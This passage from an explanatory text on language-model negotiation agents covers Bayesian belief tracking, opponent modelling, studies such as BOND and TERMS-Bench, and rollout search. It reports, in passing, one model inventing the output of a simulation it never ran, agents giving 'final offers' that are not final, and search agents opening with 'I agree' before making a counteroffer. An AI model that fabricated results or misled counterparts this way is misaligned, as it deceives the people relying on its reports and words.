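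Language models also share a reputation in a way that people do not, because thousands of users may have the same model bargain for them. If sellers learn that the model's "final offer" is rarely final, they will doubt that claim from every user's agent, including one that really has reached the limit of its budget.

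## How an agent tracks beliefs about the other side

A negotiator can learn even from a possible bluff by asking how likely the other side would have been to send the same message if they wanted something else. An agent can do this systematically by keeping a belief state, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the other side might have, and updating it as offers and messages arrive.

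### Three meanings of "belief"

Researchers use "belief" for three different things, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose two campers are dividing supplies, and one camper's agent writes in its reasoning that the other camper probably cares most about water. That is a stated belief. The agent may also keep a belief state that puts the chance of this at 60%. The third kind of belief is the information the model actually uses to choose its next offer, which could differ from both.

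In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found gaps between the information inside three open models and what the models said and did. The models played repeated matrix games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers asked the models about the hidden information and trained probes, simple statistical models that estimate it from a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. In the matrix games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

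The models therefore held useful information that they neither reported nor fully used. When the researchers shifted a model's internal activity toward a different belief, its choices in the matrix games moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models had to answer in these games with a single letter and no explanation, so models that write out their reasoning first may use this information better.

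An explicit belief state is easier to work with because people can read it, score it against the truth and feed it to a planning program.

### Updating on one message

Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. If θ (theta) is a possible set of preferences and m is a message, then

P(θ | m) = P(m | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(m | θ′) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every possible set θ′. P(θ) is the prior, the probability before the message. P(m | θ) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with those preferences would send this message. The result, P(θ | m), is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next message.

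Suppose the campers are dividing food, water and firewood. Each package is worth 5 points to a camper who ranks that item first, 4 if second and 3 if third. The agent starts by giving each of the six possible orderings a probability of one sixth. The other camper then says, "We need water." Assume a camper would say this with probability 0.6 if water ranked first, 0.3 if second and 0.1 if third.

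| Water's rank | Number of orderings | Prior, each | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.167 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| Second | 2 | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| Third | 2 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

The products for all six orderings add up to one third, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Water now has a 60% chance of ranking first, and its expected value to the speaker rises from 4 points to 4.5 (0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3). The expected values of food and firewood each fall to 3.75.

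If the camper would say "We need water" whatever their priorities, the three likelihoods are equal and the agent's beliefs don't change. This is called babbling in cheap-talk theory. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the camper would say it regardless, the likelihoods become 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55, and water's expected value rises only to about 4.13. Choosing these likelihoods is most of the difficulty in tracking beliefs, because the rest is arithmetic.

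### BOND: a language model supplies the evidence

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, built a system called BOND for this campsite game. They tested it on CaSiNo, a published collection of 1,030 conversations between people who had to divide three packages of each item. BOND works as follows:

1. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reads the dialogue so far and scores how well it fits each of the six orderings.
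2. A Bayesian module turns the scores into weights, multiplies each weight by the ordering's current probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. A menu program lists all 64 ways to divide the packages. It ranks them by the agent's own points plus the other camper's expected points under the belief state.
4. The agent uses the ranking to decide whether to accept, reject or make a counteroffer.
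5. Cui and Lin fine-tune a second 8B model, the student, on about 10,000 examples of this system's output. The student writes the six probabilities, an action, any proposed division and a message, all in one pass.

Cui and Lin call the first four steps the teacher. The teacher's scores reflect how compatible the model rates a conversation with an ordering. They are not true likelihoods, because the model does not estimate how often a camper with that ordering would say those words.

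The water example shows how a belief affects the menu. Suppose the agent ranks food first, water second and firewood third. Before the message, a package of water is worth 4 points to the agent and an expected 4 to the other camper, so who gets the water doesn't affect a division's rank. After the message, the other camper's expected value is 4.5, and the top-ranked division gives them all the water. It also gives them all the firewood, since a package is worth 3 points to the agent and an expected 3.75 to them. This leaves the agent with 15 points and the other camper with an expected 24.75. The ranking weights both sides' points equally, as λ = 1 does, so it suits a cooperative game. In a mixed-motive game, it would give the other camper a good reason to exaggerate.

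### Scoring the probabilities

Cui and Lin measure the quality of a belief state with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the truth. The true ordering counts as 1 and the other five as 0:

Brier score = (1/6) × Σ (probability − truth)²

Lower scores are better. Certainty in the right ordering scores 0, certainty in a wrong one scores 0.333, and assigning each ordering a probability of one sixth always scores 5/36, or about 0.139. In the water example, the posterior scores 0.105 if water really ranks first, 0.155 if it ranks second and 0.188 if it ranks third. With the assumed likelihoods, one fairly informative message improves the average score only a little, from 0.139 to 0.128.

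The table shows average scores over 1,054 turns from 150 conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| BOND teacher | 0.085 |
| BOND student | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules with a Bayesian update | 0.134 |
| Uniform guess | 0.139 |
| 8B model asked for probabilities directly | 0.163 |
| 8B model trained on the true orderings | 0.163 |
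| Prompted 70B model | 0.194 |

The teacher extracts information that keywords miss, and the student keeps a good part of it. But the student is overconfident. Its average confidence was 72.5%, while the ordering it rated most likely was correct only 51.8% of the time. These figures don't support Cui and Lin's description of the student's beliefs as well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A Brier score rewards both picking the right ordering and being suitably unsure, so a student can get a decent score despite considerable overconfidence.

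The comparison also makes the 70B model, Llama 3.3, look worse than it was. The model did not state any probabilities. The researchers asked it for an ordering five times and treated the share of votes as its belief, so five identical wrong answers counted as complete certainty. Five votes are a crude measure of how sure the model was. In a separate test that gave most weight to early messages, it named the exact ordering 37% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, so it had picked up something about the other camper's preferences.

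The model trained on the true orderings also did worse than the student, which learned from the teacher's probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where a model recommends flights to a user with hidden preferences. A model trained to copy a Bayesian assistant's recommendations matched that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the user's true choices. This measure favours the first model, which was trained to match the assistant. But probes also recovered the correct beliefs more accurately from that model's internal activity, so it had learned more than the assistant's final answers.

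### Does BOND count evidence twice?

A correct Bayesian update counts each piece of evidence once. An agent can score only the newest message, given the earlier ones, and multiply the result by the previous posterior. Or it can score the whole conversation and multiply the result by the original prior.

BOND's published equation multiplies by the previous posterior, but the teacher scores the whole conversation at every turn. Taken literally, the equation therefore counts the opening message again each time anyone speaks. In the water example, one update gives water a 60% chance of ranking first. If the agent reuses the same sentence over the next two turns, the chance rises to 78% and then 89%, although the camper has said nothing new. BOND limits how far one turn's scores can move the probabilities, which would slow this rise but not prevent it.

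Cui and Lin do not specify whether the teacher returns to the uniform prior at each turn. They write that the language model's attention, not Bayesian multiplication, combines the evidence over time. If so, the teacher probably resets the prior and avoids double counting, but then the equation doesn't describe what the system does. The student is overconfident, as expected if the teacher counted evidence repeatedly, but training could also have caused this.

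The researchers also tried the textbook method of scoring only the newest message and multiplying the result into the existing probabilities. It failed at every setting. Its best Brier score was 0.176, worse than a uniform guess, and the ordering it rated most likely was right only 12.8% of the time, below the 16.7% expected by chance. Part of the reason may be that a short reply such as "that works for me" means little without the offer it answers. BOND's success therefore seems to come mostly from a language model reading the whole conversation. The Bayesian part contributes a fixed list of possibilities, probabilities that people can check and a link to the menu.

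### Leaving the arithmetic to the model

Newer models may not need a separate module to update beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models eight invented protein classes, the exact probabilities of each experimental result, and a series of results. The models' posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but recent open models came very close to the exact answer with reasoning switched on. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it had not run. Once it could execute code, it wrote and ran a simulation and did about as well as an ideal Bayesian agent.

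Researchers gave these models the likelihoods. A negotiator has to estimate them, for example how often a camper who ranks water second would claim to need it, and better arithmetic does not improve that estimate. Researchers know the true likelihoods only when they have programmed the other side themselves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated negotiator whose behaviour is fully specified, including when it accepts, what it offers and what tone it takes, so researchers can compare an agent's beliefs with the exact posterior.

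An explicit belief state is still useful for long negotiations. When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate chats, the models' probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction tested. Within a single chat, the stronger models were mostly consistent. An agent that resumes talks after a week should therefore keep a written record of its probabilities. Sobotka and colleagues found that updates drifted away from Bayes' rule even within one game. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

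### Six parties and five issues

In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1 only to turn what people say into simple signals, such as "prefers issue A" or "opposes option B2", and use formulas to assign the likelihoods. The chance that a party expresses a preference for an issue is that issue's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For the campsite values, the likelihoods of "We need water" would be 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, and water's expected value would rise only to about 4.17, a much smaller update than in the earlier example.

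The agent also learns from offers, using a method from Hindriks and Tykhonov's *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008). The method assumes that negotiators start with their favourite deal and concede steadily. In the 2008 version, the expected value of an offer to the party making it falls by 5% of the maximum each round, so an offer in round 4 should be worth about 80% of the maximum to them. The agent then raises the probability of preferences under which the offer would be worth 80% and lowers the probability of those under which it would be worth 30%. Konishi and colleagues multiply the likelihoods from offers by those from messages.

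They tested the method on a negotiation over a sports facility among six parties, two with a veto. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone, and 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including both veto holders. The table shows how often the 500 negotiations run with each method ended in agreement.

| Basis of the estimates | All six agree, every party estimates | All six agree, only the leader estimates | At least five agree, every party estimates | At least five agree, only the leader estimates |
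|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and offers | 62% | 46% | 89% | 78% |
| Offers only | 56% | 45% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 guesses the scores directly | 32% | 40% | 69% | 75% |

Without explicit estimates, all six parties agreed 37% of the time and at least five agreed 76% of the time. Tracking offers raised full agreement to 56%, which accounted for most of the improvement. Tracking messages as well raised it by another six points, just short of conventional statistical significance, but slightly lowered the rate at which at least five parties agreed.

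The accuracy figures don't explain these results. The leader's average squared error was 159 with estimates from messages and offers, 163 with GPT-4.1's direct guesses, and 189 with estimates from offers alone. The direct guesses were more accurate than the estimates from offers alone, yet they led to fewer agreements. Konishi and colleagues measured only the leader's estimates, so the other five parties' guesses may have been worse.

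This method may also count evidence twice. GPT-4.1 receives the chat history and a prompt to find signals for every party, including ones it can infer from the proposed deals. An offer can therefore affect the result both directly and through a signal. If the system repeats this each round without discarding old signals, it also counts early statements again. The formulas also assume that parties are broadly truthful. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to messages that don't fit a party's offers, which would be a sensible defence against bluffing.

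### From three issues to many

Cui and Lin also tried their approach on *Deal or No Deal*. It scored 0.134 without new training examples and 0.117 with a few, on a version of the Brier scale where a uniform guess scores 0.167. They included only players who valued the three item types differently. This would rule out player A in the example pool, who values the book and each ball at 1 point.

In that game, an agent could track the item values instead of an ordering. The example pool allows 14 sets of whole-number values that add up to 10 points. Player B, who doesn't value hats, can eliminate five of them using only the game's rules and so starts with nine possibilities.

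Tracking beliefs quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of issues grows. Three issues have 6 possible orderings, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. BOND would become impractical first, because its language model scores every ordering at every turn. In the method of Konishi and colleagues, the model only extracts signals, and ordinary arithmetic updates the probabilities. But that method still requires 86,400 combinations for each opponent when there are 120 orderings of the issues and 720 patterns of preference among the options.

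Hindriks and Tykhonov addressed this problem in 2008 by having the agent learn about each issue separately. With ten issues, and ten candidate values for each issue's weight and ten for the preferences within it, the agent needs only 200 probabilities. In a ten-issue negotiation with more than seven million possible deals, this version reached a better agreement than the rival strategies, though it made some large missteps when it had no prior knowledge of the domain. The shortcut loses some information, because evidence that one issue matters most no longer automatically lowers the estimates for the others. BOND could use a similar shortcut by scoring each issue's possible ranks separately, which would take 100 scores for ten issues instead of millions.

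More issues also leave less evidence about each one, since people rarely exchange more than about ten offers. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) had eight language models estimate preferences from short lists of offers, with no Bayesian module. They compared the models with simple counting rules, which treat an issue as important if the other side rarely changes its position on it. In a four-issue negotiation about a car, the best language model's ranking of possible deals correlated at 0.80 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for the better counting rule. In an eight-issue negotiation with stronger conflict between the parties, the same counting rule reached 0.90 and the best language model 0.85. The two negotiations differ in more than the number of issues, but a counting rule needs little computation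 and is worth trying before asking a language model to score thousands of possibilities.

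## Whether better beliefs lead to better deals

An accurate belief about the other side is useful only if it leads to a better deal. For that, an agent has to infer what the other side probably wants, allow for the remaining uncertainty, and choose offers that use what it has inferred.

Better knowledge can even leave an agent worse off, as the example pool from *Deal or No Deal* shows. Suppose player A is about to take the hats and the book, for 7 points to B's 6, and then learns B's exact values. A could offer B the book for two balls, which would keep B at 6 points and raise A to 8. But if A is obliging, it might give B everything B values. The combined score would rise from 13 to 16, but A would keep only the hats, worth 6 points, one fewer than in the original deal.

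### When the seller knows what the buyer wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found much the same pattern in a simulated car sale. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms, including price, model, interior, warranty and delivery date. Each side had its own randomly drawn preferences. In the main experiments, Qwen3-235B, an open language model from 2025, played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition. An informed agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, labelled critical, important or flexible.

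In the table, a score of 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is that side's ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. Either way, the seller did not benefit from information that should have helped it. Telling only the buyer changed very little.

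The scores appear to cover completed deals only. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears (0.57 with an uninformed seller, 0.56 with an informed one) and the seller's loss grows (its score falls from 0.39 to 0.31). But the failure rates are noisy. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the uninformed condition for a later experiment, 5% of talks failed instead of 13%.

The informed agents' written reasoning reflected the list in their prompt. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from this reasoning and compared them with the other side's five most important terms. By the middle of the talks, the informed agents' accuracy was above roughly 0.7, although sellers got there more slowly than buyers. Uninformed agents also did better than chance. This is a weak test of inference, since the informed agents only had to repeat information from the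 prompt.

The agents then used their beliefs about each other badly. Sellers tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers could have charged for these concessions, but average final prices were within $1,000 of each other whether the seller or the buyer gave way on the model or interior. In the 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

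Cosentino and colleagues also measured whether an agent that conceded on one term improved its own position on others in the same offer. It usually did not, and in the one-sided conditions the informed agent tended to get the least in return. This measure misses any reward in the other side's next offer, but the final scores suggest that such rewards were rare for sellers.

To make agents ask for something each time they gave something up, a second experiment required both agents to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a complete package before every offer. Among informed pairs, this left the combined score almost unchanged (1.165 without the requirement, 1.159 with it), and failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. In one transcript, the buyer proposed a sensible exchange and the seller answered with a different sensible exchange that conflicted with it. The researchers suggest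 that agents need plans covering several turns, which search is meant to provide.

Both sides used the template, so it could have made each a tougher bargainer without changing how they split the gains. The experiment is better evidence about efficiency, on which the template had no effect. Telling each side the other's priorities did improve efficiency, reducing the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract from 0.084 to 0.053. Better beliefs therefore made the deals in this study more efficient, but did not get the agent that held them a better deal.

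### How much of the shortfall comes from poor beliefs

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses TERMS-Bench to separate poor inference from poor use of information. The agent haggles with a program over a single price for up to ten rounds. The program's hidden type consists of its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas determine its decisions, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words.

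Suppose the program is a neutral seller of average urgency with a limit of $100, and it opens at $200. With each new offer, it gives up about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit. If the buyer holds firm, its next offers are $174, $155 and $141, ignoring some random noise. It concedes more slowly if the buyer has recently made large concessions. Conciliatory programs are more likely to accept an offer from a firm opponent and aggressive ones are less likely, so an agent that correctly identifies the program's stance should do better.

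Thirteen models each played 1,800 episodes against six styles of counterpart. In a third of the episodes, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, but their share of the surplus ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 19%. A simple rule that always conceded 30% of the distance to its own limit got 39%.

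The models also reported their beliefs about the hidden type, but the accuracy of these beliefs poorly predicted how much surplus a model earned. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and ranked ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and ranked fifth. No frontier model's beliefs improved over the ten rounds, and some got worse.

To find out what better beliefs would be worth, Zhang and colleagues replayed the episodes with extra information. They compared four results:

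1. The unaided agent's earnings.
2. Its earnings when it receives the exact posterior each round.
3. Its earnings when it learns the true type.
4. The earnings of an optimal strategy that a computer works out from the program's formulas.

The table divides the gap between the unaided agent and the computed optimum into the share each step contributes. The three shares always sum to 100%, so any two determine the third.

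| Model | Gain from the exact posterior | Further gain from the true type | Remaining distance to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

For GPT-4o-mini, almost all of the gap came from how it acted on its beliefs. Telling it the other side's limit, urgency and stance hardly improved its bargaining. Giving it the exact posterior slightly lowered its earnings, hence the negative entry. The extra numbers may have distracted it.

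The stronger models made good use of the true type but got little from the exact posterior. A small example shows how these two kinds of help differ. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $150 and has one final offer to make. The seller's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $130. An offer of $130 always earns $20. An offer of $100 earns $50 half the time, or $25 on average, so it is the better choice. A buyer who knew the limit could match it and would average $35.

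The example also shows how Opus 4.7 could beat the "optimum". Zhang and colleagues' computed strategy is optimized for a player who, like the buyer who averages $25, has only probabilities for the true type. An agent with the true type could play imperfectly, average $30 and still come out ahead. The computation also rounds limits and urgency to a coarse grid, which may slightly lower the strategy's payoff.

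Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the stronger models' gap to uncertainty, but the optimum faces the same uncertainty and earns more. Perfect use of the exact posterior would have closed about 100% of the gap, but Opus 4.7 closed 1%. Its main weakness was therefore choosing offers under uncertainty, and learning the true type, which real negotiators rarely do, removed the need for that skill. For the same reason, a remaining distance of zero does not mean that Grok 4.20 played perfectly once it knew the type. The percentages can also exaggerate small effects, because the strong models started with much smaller gaps than GPT-4o-mini.

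### Losing money by listening

The messages in TERMS-Bench should help an agent infer the other side's stance. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of counterparts that follow the same pricing formulas. In each pair, one counterpart varies its tone with its stance and latest move, while the other always sounds neutral and noncommittal.

All 13 models captured less of the surplus from the more expressive counterpart. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine models. The program's words gave accurate information but never affected its prices or decisions, so an agent that ignored them would have done equally well against both counterparts.

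Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to models conceding too much after friendly messages and reacting badly to threatening ones. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a message's information from that of its tone, since an expressive counterpart is also more emotional. When the researchers used real Amazon products with reference prices, the loss shrank for all 11 models they tested. A public price may have given the agents a more reliable guide than tone.

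### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies suggest that inference is not the main problem, but they differ on whether knowing more about the other side helps. Opus 4.7 did much better when it knew its counterpart's type, while the Qwen sellers did no better when they knew the buyer's priorities.

Differences between the games partly explain this. When price is the only issue, an agent that knows the other side's limit knows almost everything it needs to make an offer, because it can aim for that limit without going past it. A ranked list of the buyer's priorities in a ten-term sale provides no such target. The seller learns that the buyer cares about the warranty, but not how much the buyer would pay for it or which package would make the buyer walk away, so it still has to work out which combination of terms to propose.

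The opponents also differed: in TERMS-Bench the opponent is a program that follows its formulas regardless of what information the agent has, while the seller in the car sale faced another language model, which could accept each generous offer and ask for more.

The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of game. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly 2026 models, at their highest reasoning settings where available, and the weakest model in their study also failed to profit from knowing the true type. Newer models might handle the car sale better. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

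### Do agents act on the beliefs they state?

Some of the trouble may come from a weak connection between the belief an agent reports and the move it makes. In the campsite game, BOND writes out six probabilities before each action. Cui and Lin replaced the probabilities its student model had written with complete certainty in the correct ordering, then let the model finish its turn. This changed the action or offer on only 1.5% of turns, and certainty in a wrong ordering changed it on 1.8%. When the correct belief did change the action or offer, the new one was closer to the human player's choice 5 times and further from it 11 times.

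An agent that used its stated belief would respond very differently to these two changes. The student had learned to copy the teacher's probabilities and actions from the same conversations, so it could produce either one without using the other.

The student's ordinary play fits this explanation. Cui and Lin examined 181 turns that involved a decision or an offer. The student did what BOND's menu program would recommend, given the student's own probabilities, on 42% of turns both when its leading guess was right and when it was wrong. In a similar test, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model's offers matched the best division under its own stated ordering on 31% of the turns where it made a clear offer. A version of the student trained without probabilities matched human decisions slightly more often than the full version.

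In the teacher, by contrast, the menu program calculates the action directly from the probabilities. Yet when Cui and Lin gave that program equal probabilities for all six orderings, its decisions to accept or reject agreed with people's slightly more often than before (0.926 against 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and its offers stayed about as similar to people's. Beliefs may still be useful in the campsite game, because all of these scores measure how closely the system imitates people, who may bargain badly. Cui and Lin did not measure how many points better beliefs would earn.

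An agent can correctly calculate that a deal would lose money and still try to accept it. In one price negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that valued an item at $41.40 tried to accept an offer of $55, although it wrote in its private explanation that this would lose money and ended with "reject instead". *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model tried to accept a losing price 13 times in 270 negotiations, and that in 11 of those cases it recommended refusing in its explanation. Software blocked all 13 deals.

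### When both sides know more

Erdogan and colleagues mainly asked how much information negotiating agents should receive. They tested ten models, including several of the newest, and every agent in a negotiation was a copy of the same model. The agents received only their own values, a coarse hint about the others, or everyone's exact values.

In the main trading game, two agents exchange units of two resources. The coarse hint tells each agent which resource the other prefers. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 180 and B gains 20. If B instead gives only one Y for the two X, A gains 85 and B gains 65, but their combined gain falls from 200 to 150.

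If B knew only that A prefers Y, B would hesitate to make that second offer, since A might refuse. If B knows A's exact values, B can see that A would still come out well ahead. Detailed knowledge therefore makes it easier for a negotiator to claim more value for itself with an offer that lowers the total.

Several strong models reached deals with a smaller total gain with exact values than with rankings. GPT-6 Sol's pairs fell from 97.7% of the maximum total gain to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's from 97.2% to 88.4%. In the markets that gave B more room for counteroffers that raised its own gain at the expense of the total, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 of them per negotiation, up from 0.63. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, and A's fell by 22.5.

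Other models improved, Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. They had been missing good trades, so they had more to gain from better information. GPT-6 Sol was already finding nearly all of them and could use the information only to argue over how to split the gains.

If that is right, exact information should become more useful as good deals get harder to find. It did in markets with ten resources, where it raised total gains for nine of the ten models compared with rankings and left GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. Exact values had hurt GPT-5.1 with two resources, but with ten they raised its result from 63.8% to 80.4%. This fits the car sale, where knowing each other's priorities brought the ten-term contracts closer to Pareto-optimality. It also fits Konishi and colleagues' six-party negotiation, where acceptable deals were rare and explicit estimates helped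 the parties find them.

Conversation can replace some of this information. When Erdogan and colleagues extended the two-resource talks from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents started out knowing only their own values, but 2.8 if they already knew everything.

Whether an agent can profit from private knowledge also depends on when it moves. In a price negotiation with two messages, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When the seller named the price, sellers who alone knew the buyer's limit earned more with all ten models than when both sides knew only whether a deal was possible. When the buyer named the price, this knowledge did not help sellers with nine of the ten models. This helps to explain why the better-informed players got the smaller share in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice sales, where both sides could keep making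 offers.

When both sides had exact information, moving first became even more valuable. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the only offer took 97.3% of the surplus, up from 68.8%, and those who had to respond got 0.4%. Longer talks reduced this advantage for most models, but not for Grok 4.7. At six messages, its copies went from agreeing in 80% of negotiations to all of them, but the splits became far more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues score this as a large decline because their measure rewards equal division. Judged only by total gains, it would be an improvement, because the pairs completed more deals.

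The losses were most serious where nobody could revise an offer. In a sealed auction with three buyers and three sellers, exact information led every model to ask for more as a seller and nearly every model to bid less as a buyer. Many profitable trades failed because the buyer's bid no longer reached the seller's asking price. Claude Opus 5.5's total gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%.

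Pairing different models gave broadly similar results, so these effects don't occur only when a model negotiates with a copy of itself. But all the main runs used low reasoning effort. With higher effort, the weaker traders might find good exchanges from rankings alone, or the stronger ones might become even better at claiming value.

A neutral party can use detailed information without giving either side an advantage. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose the trade with the highest total gain, which the two agents could only accept or refuse. With four models, this mediator came close to the maximum total gain when it had exact information, which had harmed direct bargaining in the same markets.

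Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried a related approach with people. Pairs first agreed on the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and suggested a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Once they had a deal, a buyer could safely admit to being in a hurry, because the seller could no longer use it to raise the price.

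## How an agent searches ahead in a negotiation

The agents in the simulated car sale seemed to need to plan several turns ahead. Search can let them do this, and much of its value comes from considering what happens after a refusal.

Suppose an agent can ask for a deal worth 9, 8 or 7 points to itself, and the other side would accept these demands with probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. If the agent has only one chance, it should ask for 7, which earns 6.65 points on average (0.95 × 7). Now suppose the talks continue after a refusal 90% of the time, and the agent then asks for 7. If the other side refuses the first demand, this second chance is worth 0.9 × 6.65, or about 5.99 points.

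| Opening demand | Chance of acceptance | Value with one chance | Value with a second chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 2.70 | 2.70 + 0.70 × 5.99 = 6.89 |
| 8 | 70% | 5.60 | 5.60 + 0.30 × 5.99 = 7.40 |
| 7 | 95% | 6.65 | 6.65 + 0.05 × 5.99 = 6.95 |

Opening at 8 is now best. An agent that considered only the next reply would ask for 7 and give up nearly half a point.

This advice depends on accurate estimates. If the other side actually accepts 8 only 40% of the time, opening at 8 is worth 6.79 and 7 is best again. Opening at 7 is also best if people walk out more readily, because 8 beats 7 only when the talks continue after more than about 63% of refusals.

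The calculation also assumes that a refusal reveals nothing about the other side. If the other side has a fixed limit, refusing 8 lowers the chance that they will accept 7 from 95% to 83%, and if they have refused 7, they will refuse it again. Opening at 8 is then worth about 7.2 points, compared with 6.65 for opening at 7. A good search should therefore update its beliefs inside the simulation too.

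### Longer reasoning, more candidates and search

An agent that searches drafts several messages, simulates the other side's replies and the rest of the talks, and scores each draft by the deal that the simulated talks end in. An agent can also spend extra computation on a message without searching. It can reason for longer before it replies, which may or may not include thinking about the other side's answer. Or it can use best-of-N sampling, in which it drafts several messages and a judge, often the same model, picks the most promising from the drafts alone.

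*EpiAgent* (2026) includes a step that looks one reply ahead. In one of its examples, a buyer has just proposed $40 and believes that the seller is patient, with a target of $80 and a bottom line of $60. The model has to predict the seller's most likely response. This prediction uses the belief state, but looking one reply ahead would not reveal the advantage of opening at 8 in the example above, because that advantage comes from what follows the refusal.

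### Rollouts in *Deal or No Deal*

Lewis and colleagues built agents in 2017 that sampled ten candidates before each message and ran five rollouts for each, simulating the conversation to the end. The agent scored each ending by its own points, reduced according to the chance that the two players would record different deals. It then sent the candidate with the highest average score.

The agent needed no separate model of its partner because its network had learned from whole human conversations and could predict either speaker's next words. The network wasn't given the partner's item values, so it predicted what a typical partner might say.

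Search corrected a bias toward accepting offers. A network that picks likely messages tends to accept because there are few ways to say yes and many ways to word a counteroffer, so each particular wording of a counteroffer is unlikely. The table shows average scores out of 10, with failed talks counted as zero. The "imitation model" is the network trained only on human conversations.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deals with the imitation model | Score with people | Deals with people |
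|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation model with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Self-play training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Self-play training with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Adding rollouts to the imitation model raised its score by 1.9 points against a copy of that model but by only 0.5 against people. The copy was the same network that the rollouts used to simulate the partner. The search agents often repeated a demand in new words, which worked on the imitation model, but many people preferred to leave with nothing rather than accept. The agent with both self-play training and rollouts earned 8.0 points per deal with people, but it closed so few deals that its overall average was slightly below that of the plain imitation model.

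The agents also tended to start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulation encouraged this because the network predicted that such words would help an offer go through. In the human conversations, these words usually came at the end, and partners rarely argued with them.

### Why tree search needs changes for bargaining

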